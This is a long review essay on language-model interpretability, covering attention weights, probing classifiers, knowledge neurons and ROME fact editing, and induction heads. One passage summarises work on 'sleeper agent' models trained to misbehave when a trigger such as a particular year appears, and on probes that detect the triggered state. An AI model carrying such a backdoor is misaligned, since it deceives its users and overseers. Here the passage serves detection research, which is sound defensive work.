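Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, took a more favourable view. They grouped vectors by the rank of their attention weights and measured how much information each group carried about the model's output. With a recurrent encoder and one common way of computing attention scores, vectors with higher weights tended to be more informative. The ranking was of little use when the weights were nearly equal.

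Jain and Wallace had found only a weak link between a word's attention weight and its importance to the prediction in the same kind of network. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that attention tracks informative vectors, because a word's vector may contain information from other words. Wen and colleagues also found that adversarial weights still tracked the informative vectors, and interpreted this as evidence that attention is robust. But if two very different sets of weights both track the informative vectors, we can't use that to tell which set explains the prediction.

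Most of this evidence came from models that classify texts or pick answers from them. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested models that generate text, including GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two small versions of LLaMA. They asked whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model keep track of earlier text by attracting attention. To find out, they raised the scores of these tokens before the softmax step in every head:

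new score = old score + δ, for articles, prepositions and punctuation only

With δ at 2, attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but the models gained little or nothing. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement. OPT improved at some short distances but got worse at a longer one, so the net effect was about zero. The larger LLaMA seemed to get worse, though only two runs support that result.

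Adding commas between clauses did less damage to predictions than adding random words. Dangal and Shakya infer that tokens such as commas matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they get. However, the random words also went into random places, so position may explain part of the difference.

The intervention is a crude test of attention as explanation. It changed every head in the same way, and a trained model may already be close to its best settings, so forcing attention elsewhere might not help even if attention mattered a great deal. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five places back, but many of the predictions concerned much longer distances.

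Another of their arguments conflicts with their own figures. They say that how quickly attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, and cite OPT and the smaller LLaMA as their best evidence. But over 80 tokens, attention fell less in OPT (82%) than in LLaMA (90%), and OPT retrieved the right name more often (84% of the time, against 58.5%). That is what one would expect if the rate mattered, although two models are too few to establish a link.

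The question matters in practice because some generative systems save memory by discarding earlier tokens that have received little attention, assuming they will not be needed. Dangal and Shakya warn that this may discard useful information, but they did not test such a system.

Some researchers still offer attention weights as explanations. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. For each law, the model computes attention weights over the sentences of the case description, and the researchers treat the sentences with high weights as "most responsible" for the prediction.

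This design avoids the main problem with recurrent networks because the model encodes each sentence separately, so a weight on a sentence applies to that sentence and not to a mixture of the whole text. Pawar and colleagues also evaluated their explanations with a counterfactual test and human judges. A high weight still does not guarantee that a sentence decided the outcome, since another sentence may support the same prediction. A lawyer using the system could check by deleting the highlighted sentence and running the model again.

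## Probing accuracy as evidence of use, 2016–2026

Researchers use a probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from activations that a model has already computed. Unlike attention weights, the probe is not part of the model's own calculation. From about 2016, probing became one of the main ways to study language models. When a probe could read grammar from a model's activations, many researchers concluded that the model knew grammar or used it.

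### How a linear probe works

To probe for parts of speech, a researcher starts with sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The researcher runs the sentences through a trained model and stores the activation for each word at one layer. The probe then calculates a score for every possible label:

score of a label = w · h + b

Here h is the word's activation, and w and b are the weights and bias for that label. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Training changes only the probe's weights and biases, not the model. If h has 768 numbers, as in the smaller version of BERT, and there are 45 labels, the probe has 45 × 768 = 34,560 weights. Some researchers use a *nonlinear* probe, a small neural network with one or more layers of neurons between h and the scores.

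A probe's accuracy is the share of correct guesses it makes on words that were not in its training data. It measures how well that probe, trained on one set of labels, can predict a property from one set of activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes early studies that inferred much more from accuracy. Some took a probe's failure to mean that the property was absent from the activations, while others took a probe's success as evidence of how the model did its own task.

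### BERT's layers as a grammar pipeline

Older language software analysed a sentence in stages. It labelled the parts of speech, worked out the grammatical structure, picked out names, decided who did what to whom, and finally matched expressions that refer to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for the results of these stages in BERT. Their probes read a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights during training. The average position of those weights indicates how deep in the network the useful information lies:

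centre of gravity = sum of (layer number × weight of that layer)

A probe with half its weight on layer 2 and half on layer 6 would have a centre of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. Tenney and colleagues also added layers one at a time and recorded how much each one improved the probe.

By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by grammatical structure, who did what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same thing. Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then identified it as the thing that somebody "smoked", and at later layers labelled it as an organisation (the sports team).

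Tenney and colleagues wrote in their abstract that "the regions responsible for each step appear in the expected sequence". The word "responsible" suggests that these layers perform the steps. But they also warned in the paper that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used", and their experiments support only that more cautious reading.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

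Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word can memorise its usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorisation. In their *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech, which stays the same in every sentence. For example, "light" might be labelled a preposition both in "the light is on", where it is a noun, and in "they light the fire", where it is a verb. No model could have learned these labels from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

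selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

These are results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe did almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first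 layer, which helps a probe memorise.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard the labels were to learn. Suppose one person has the activations and the labels, and wants to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. If both have the same probe, the cost of sending a label is

cost in bits = −log₂(probability that the probe gives to the correct label)

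A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 0.25 costs 2. With 45 equally likely labels, each costs about 5.5 bits. In one version of the method, the sender pays that full price for the first 0.1% of the labels. Both people train a probe on those, use it to send the next portion more cheaply, train again on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe picks it up early and the total stays low. For ELMo, the totals were:

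| Layer | Accuracy, real / random labels (%) | Cost, real / random labels (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicts the random labels more accurately than the real ones, but the real labels have the shorter description length. At layer 1, the two sets of labels differ by less than six points in accuracy but fivefold in description length. The results also changed little between probes of different sizes, so researchers no longer have to search for a selective probe.

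Control tasks are also flawed, because they rely on the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for accuracy on random labels. The random labels depend only on which word is present, and a model's activations contain that information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption and reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests had suggested that the method was unusually selective.

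### What a perfect probe would find

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a more radical objection. BERT computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so they cannot contain less either:

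information about grammar in BERT's activations = information about grammar in the sentence

A powerful enough probe could reconstruct the sentence from BERT's activations and analyse its grammar from scratch, so its score would depend on the language and not on BERT. The same is true of any property that can be computed from the input. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between a probe learning the task and activations encoding the structure. They therefore recommend that researchers who want to measure how much information is present use the best probe they can train, however complex.

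Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT in 11 languages with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT provided more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five languages. It provided more about grammatical relations in all 11, but by 12% at most. In theory, BERT can never provide less information than fixed word vectors, so the shortfalls must come from probes with too little training data. Real probes are therefore far from perfect, and how easily they can extract information still matters. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that researchers define ease of extraction more precisely. Description length is one attempt at a definition, but the model may not use even an easily extracted property to produce its answers.

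### Properties the model did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on tasks for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another. In one experiment, they used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose the answer. They trained one network on these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs. With one recurrent design, probes identified tense with 82.8% accuracy in the first network and 82.9% in the second (guessing would score 50%). Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

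Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When training started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense in the same design fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not the training pairs varied in tense.

Ravichander and colleagues ran a cleaner test with an artificial language. Each example was a pair of strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and the network had to determine whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet probes detected it with accuracy far above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. Using a larger probe did not always recover more of it.

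These experiments refute the inference from "a probe can read it" to "the model uses it". They leave open whether BERT uses grammar.

### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property from BERT's activations and checking whether BERT became worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe and removed the direction w on which it relied from every activation h:

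new h = h − (h · w ÷ w · w) × w

If h is (4, 3) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then h · w is 4.8 and w · w is 1. The new activation is (4 − 2.88, 3 − 3.84) = (1.12, −0.84), and its value along w is zero. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so they repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing anything from an activation can do damage. As a baseline, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, and counted a property as used only if removing it did more harm. BERT could see each word that it had to predict in this test, so it started at about 94% accuracy:

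| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

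Probes could detect where phrases began and ended, but removing that information did no harm at this point in the network. Removing part-of-speech information did a lot of harm, especially for small grammatical words. In some sentences, the network's output changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm caused by removal, although six properties are too few to be conclusive.

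The evidence on grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall to 7.1% suggests, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much. In a second test, BERT had to infer a hidden word from its context, as it does in training. Removing grammatical relations and removing random directions both cut accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%. Under Elazar and colleagues' own criterion, this result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

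They also removed information about parts of speech from one layer at a time. When the words were visible, accuracy fell most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points, although Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech earliest in the pipeline. When the words were hidden, layer 12 and the layers around layer 3 mattered most. The pipeline claim therefore describes only the order in which properties become easy to read, which is not always the order in which BERT relies on them.

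### When removal takes too much

Using a probe to remove a property from a network's representations works only if the probe has found the right direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may fail to find it, even when the property alone would allow perfect accuracy. A standard method of training linear probes looks for the widest gap between two groups, and a correlated property can widen that gap, so the probe may use that property too.

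Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for profession and the second for gender, and the hardest examples for a gender probe are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Gender alone separates them by a gap of 2. The direction (1, 1), which combines both numbers equally, separates them by about 2.8, so the probe prefers it. Now remove that direction from two people with the same profession but different genders:

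(1, 3) becomes (−1, 1)

(1, −3) becomes (2, −2)

Both had a profession value of 1 before the removal, but afterwards one has −1 and the other 2, so a classifier that had used only profession now treats them differently because of their gender. Kumar and colleagues point out that the classifier's accuracy would also fall, and that a researcher using amnesic probing would take this as evidence that it had relied on gender. On four datasets, they found that the more closely the property correlated with the main task, the more useful information the removal destroyed. Parts of speech correlate closely with the words that BERT predicts, so the amnesic results may well have the same problem.

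Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study with two gentler methods. *Mean projection* compares the average activation of words that have a label with the average of all other words, and removes that one direction for each label. *LEACE* comes with a proof that it removes everything a linear probe could use. These are BERT's word accuracies after removing the property and, following the slash, after removing the same number of random directions:

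| Property | Original method (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.74 / 4.67 | 79.49 / 93.98 | 86.82 / 93.71 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.60 / 4.86 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 70.96 / 94.01 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 72.95 / 90.21 | 86.87 / 94.05 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

In this rerun, the original method failed its own baseline for two of the three properties. The gentler methods passed for all three, with much smaller effects. Removing information about the 45 parts of speech lowered BERT's score by 82 points in 2020, but by only 29 or 23 points with the gentler methods. The evidence still supports the claim that BERT uses this information, but less than first estimated. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because the average difference between nouns and verbs includes anything else that tends to differ between them.

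### The model that plays Othello

Probing combined with intervention has had one well-known success, which involved the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves. The model was never given the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Nonlinear probes identified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations with an error rate below 2%, while linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong.

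Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe decoded a different board. The model's predictions mostly switched to moves legal on the new board, even when no real game could reach it. They concluded that the model kept a nonlinear representation of the board.

Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the model uses a simpler code, which records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes recovered this code almost perfectly, and changing an activation along the probe's direction changed the predicted moves as expected.

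A little algebra explains why linear probes for black and white had failed. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If 1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

colour = m × t

A linear probe can only calculate a weighted sum, such as p × m + q × t + b. To separate black from white, it would need a positive score for both black cases (m and t both 1, or both −1) and a negative score for both white ones (one of them 1 and the other −1). The two black scores add up to 2b, and so do the two white scores, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, which gives 1 for black and −1 for white. Some of the complexity that Li and colleagues attributed to the model was therefore in their probe.

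A better account replaced the nonlinear one, but both kinds of intervention supported the central claim that the model uses information about the board to choose legal moves. Later work questioned how general that knowledge is. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong argued that the model works out the board from many narrow rules, each covering particular patterns of moves. Vafa and colleagues reported that a version trained on championship games often failed to treat two lists of moves as equivalent when they led to the same board. In later experiments, they found that an Othello model adapted to new tasks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. These results are evidence against calling this knowledge a complete model of the game.

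### Probes with declared controls

By 2025, some researchers were designing controls for their own data from the start. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) adapts the random part-of-speech task to a collection of African-language texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Patches from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only from the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control by an average of 0.284 for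 one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so they were detecting more than position.

A control can be unreliable too. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for signs that a model had seen a benchmark's questions in training. A probe can separate those questions from other text by topic or style alone, so Braun subtracted an estimate of that effect and compared the remainder with results from shuffled labels. One result looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the estimate varied more between random splits of the data than the shuffled results did, and allowing for this raised the p-value to 0.0745. The corrected method also failed to detect contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, so a negative result from it is not good evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

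Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to show that information is readable, compare layers, check for sensitive information and suggest hypotheses to test by intervention. They advise against treating low probe accuracy as proof that a property is absent.

Some practical tasks require only that information can be read from a model's activations, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave badly when a trigger appears, such as a particular year. The team computed a direction from the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 0.99 on the same scale, although the team found it without using examples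 of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Such a detector can work without any explanation of how the model produces the behaviour. But MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the success to an unusually large difference between the activations for triggered and untriggered inputs, and a model that nobody had trained to have a trigger might not show such a large difference.

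## Facts stored in particular neurons and layers, 2020–2026

When a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", the answer is not in the prompt, so it must come from the model's weights. From 2020, researchers tried to find which weights store such facts. They looked mainly at the feed-forward layers, which had been studied much less than attention.

### A layer read as a memory

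A transformer alternates attention with feed-forward layers, also called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position in the text separately. These layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out the biases, a feed-forward layer computes

output = f(x · k₁) × v₁ + f(x · k₂) × v₂ + …

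Here x is the list of numbers at one position, and f is a function such as the ReLU. Each neuron has a *key* k (its incoming weights) and a *value* v (its outgoing weights). The better the input matches a key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds to its output. Suppose x is (1, 2), the keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the values are (2, 0) and (0, 5). The first key gives 3 and the second gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output is 3 × (2, 0) + 0 × (0, 5) = (6, 0), so the layer has "looked up" the first value.

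Any layer with this formula fits the description, whatever it has learned. To find out what the memories contain, Geva and colleagues took 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and showed annotators the 25 text openings that most activated each one. The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, such as text ending in "substitutes" or text about television shows, but the average was 3.6, so many of these neurons may be polysemantic. Patterns found in top examples also may not hold elsewhere, as happened with neuron 221 in BERT.

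Geva and colleagues compared each value's top-ranked word with the actual next word in the example that most activated its key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any of its values. A layer's output is usually a blend of many memories, which makes it less likely that one neuron holds one fact.

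### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT. They used prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and gave every feed-forward neuron a score:

score = a × average slope of P as the neuron's activation rises from 0 to a

P is the probability of the correct answer, and a is the neuron's normal activation. They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most wordings of a fact, called them *knowledge neurons*, and found an average of 4.13 per fact. The average is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off until it fell between two and five.

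Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Either change to neurons chosen for their high activation lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes, so zeroing the knowledge neurons would reduce a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, leaving much of the model's recall intact.

The suppression test is also weaker than it looks, because Dai and colleagues had selected neurons for roughly the effect they then measured. A neuron's score is the average slope of the answer's probability as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its original value, multiplied by that value. This equals how much the answer's probability falls when the neuron is set to zero.

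Two other results are more independent. The neurons were more active on web sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, than on sentences that mentioned only the first (activation of 0.485 against 0.019). Dai and colleagues also rewrote the outgoing weights of about four neurons to replace one answer with another. This made the new answer the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons.

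### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. For the Space Needle, it works like this:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher stores all its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
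3. **Restored run.** The researcher keeps the noise but puts back one stored activation, at one position and layer, and lets the model continue from there.

effect = P("Seattle") with noise and one restored activation − P("Seattle") with noise alone

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report that the probability of "Seattle" for this prompt was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.4, its effect would be 0.399. Repeating the restoration for every position and layer produces a map of where it has the largest effect. When tracing feed-forward layers, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, which makes the map less precise.

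Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Needle") in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

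Restoring an activation might help only because later layers use it to identify the subject as the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the feed-forward layers at that position frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring those in higher layers still did. Freezing attention had no similar effect. This is good evidence that the middle feed-forward layers help turn a subject's name into facts about it. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers retrieve the facts and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

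### Rewriting the fact

To test this account, they tried to change facts in a single feed-forward layer. Their method, *ROME* (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the layer's outgoing weights, W, as one large memory. The key k is now the whole list of neuron activations at the end of the subject's name, not the incoming weights of one neuron. In simplified form, the edit is

new W = W + (v − W × k) × k ÷ (k · k)

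If W, k and the desired output v were single numbers, with W = 3, k = 2 and v = 10, the new W would be 3 + (10 − 6) × 2 ÷ 4 = 5, and 5 × 2 = 10. The full version includes a correction, estimated from Wikipedia text, that limits the effect on other keys. ROME finds v by searching for an output that makes the model give the new answer, so the edit is almost guaranteed to succeed on the original prompt.

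Paraphrases and similar subjects are a harder test. These are results for GPT-2 XL, as percentages of cases:

| Edit | New answer beats old | Same, on paraphrases | Similar subjects keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician", but it did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor. Edits to the middle layers, roughly where the traces had peaked, carried over best to paraphrases. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

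### Whether the trace finds the right layer

Hase and colleagues noticed that this match was between averages. If tracing shows where a particular fact is, an edit to that fact should work best in the layers where its own trace is strongest. They checked 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, answered correctly. Many of these facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with

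edit success = (P after the edit − P before) ÷ (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

This is partly because there was little variation to explain within a layer. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But that is also a problem for the original argument, because edits worked almost equally well in layers where the trace had found little. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts. Tracing was most useful when the edit had to make the model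 produce the correct answer from a noisy input, as in tracing itself, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

An edit can change a model's answer without changing the layer that stores the fact, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. For example, three layers might contribute 0, 3 and 1 to the model's preference for "Seattle" over "Paris", a total of 4. If an edit makes the first layer, which never stored the fact, contribute −10, the total becomes −6 and the model answers "Paris", even though the second layer still stores the original fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME overrides stored information in a similar way, though they left this for others to test.

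Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem in work that linked truthfulness to particular attention heads. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 heads, and a simple edit to those heads made the model's answers more truthful. The same kind of edit to random heads had much less effect, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen set. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked about as well as retraining across the whole model, and none of the five had high probing accuracy. The earlier work studied truthfulness rather than stored facts, but it also inferred a location from a successful edit.

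### The same method applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the search for knowledge neurons to the English grammar rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones, both in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts.

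Suppressing the plural neuron made words such as "these", "both" and "several" less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but does not require them. This suggests that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a grammatical rule. Suppression reversed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect word in at most 5.2% of sentences, so the choice usually depends more on the rest of the network than on these neurons.

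Niu and colleagues also found that ROME's edits did not carry over to rewordings of the same fact, as a change in knowledge should. After an edit changed GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues called the knowledge-neuron thesis "at best, an oversimplification" and argued that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

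The Rome example is weak evidence against Meng and colleagues, who had already said that the model stores a fact separately in each direction. The toothache example is stronger. But both examples concern what kind of information the layers store, and a pattern of word use must also be stored somewhere in the weights. Niu and colleagues' causal traces are more relevant to location. They did not show the division of roles between feed-forward layers and attention for grammar, or for many of the facts.

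### Old facts under new ones

If ROME overrides facts without removing them, the old answers should be recoverable. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this on three models by looking for a mask, a single set of weights in the edited layer whose removal would undo many edits. They trained the mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on edits to other subjects. Removing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights made the models prefer the original answer in 68% to 82% of the new cases, compared with at most 7.2% before the removal.

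The mask cannot have supplied these answers, since it was not trained on those facts. The original facts must have survived, although the experiment does not show whether they were in the edited layer or elsewhere. Holmov and colleagues attribute the override to attention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it normally pushed towards the original one, and later attention layers added to the effect. When they applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. An override would also explain why edits fail to spread to related facts.

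### What the middle layers still explain

The case for the middle feed-forward layers does not depend on editing, because the freezing experiment supports it directly and Hase and colleagues accept that tracing revealed the role of these layers at the end of the subject's name. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes probing and editing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, but the editing evidence is much weaker than it seemed in 2022.

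It is less clear how far the account extends beyond GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, attention contributes more to the recall of facts than feed-forward layers do. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether the pattern is general or specific to the short subject-and-object facts that editing studies use. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), on a newer editing method, describes storage as "distributed but partially localizable". This claim is narrower than the claim that each fact is stored in a few neurons or one layer, and it fits the evidence better.

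The stronger version of the claim persists. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, credits Meng and colleagues with first proving that GPT models store facts in modules that can be edited locally. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that edits to medical facts in two LLaMA models worked best in layers 4 to 8, and concludes that these models store medical knowledge mainly in their shallower layers. Hase and colleagues had undermined this inference two years earlier. A more direct test would be to freeze those layers while the model processes the name of a disease or drug, and see whether it can still recall the facts.

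## Attention heads and circuits with named jobs, 2021–2026

In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a type of attention head they called an *induction head*, whose job they could work out from its weights. Their explanation was more detailed than "this head finds direct objects", because it specified which earlier head the induction head depends on, what it copies and how that changes the prediction of the next word. A more detailed explanation makes more testable predictions.

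### Copying in two steps

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a model has read

red kite, red

and has to predict the next token. Two heads in different layers make "kite" more likely:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* adds to each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "kite" now also holds "comes after red".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "red" gives most of its attention weight to the position that holds "comes after red". It copies the token there, "kite", and raises its *logit*, the score that softmax later turns into a probability.

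The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it is not a list of memorised phrases. The rule normally needs at least two layers, because the second head uses the first head's output.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made a much larger claim. They proposed that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning* in large models, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it as

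in-context learning score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

In the models with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, and the gap between the two losses grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in the same short period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much of a gap. The researchers then altered the design so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer, and one-layer models showed the abrupt change too.

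The strongest evidence came from ablations of small attention-only models, where almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues wrote that "there doesn't seem to really be an alternative mechanism", but only about a two-layer model of this kind whose weights they had already worked through. They had no ablations for their largest models and rated the evidence there as correlational. They also suggested that in large models, other kinds of cooperating heads might form at the same time and together contribute more than induction heads.

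### Heads that carry a task

A different kind of head turned out to matter more for *few-shot learning*, an important form of in-context learning. In few-shot learning, a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". Copying an earlier answer would not help, because "small" has not appeared. Two research teams had independently found heads whose outputs encode the task, in this case "give the opposite". Adding such an output, called a *function vector*, to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

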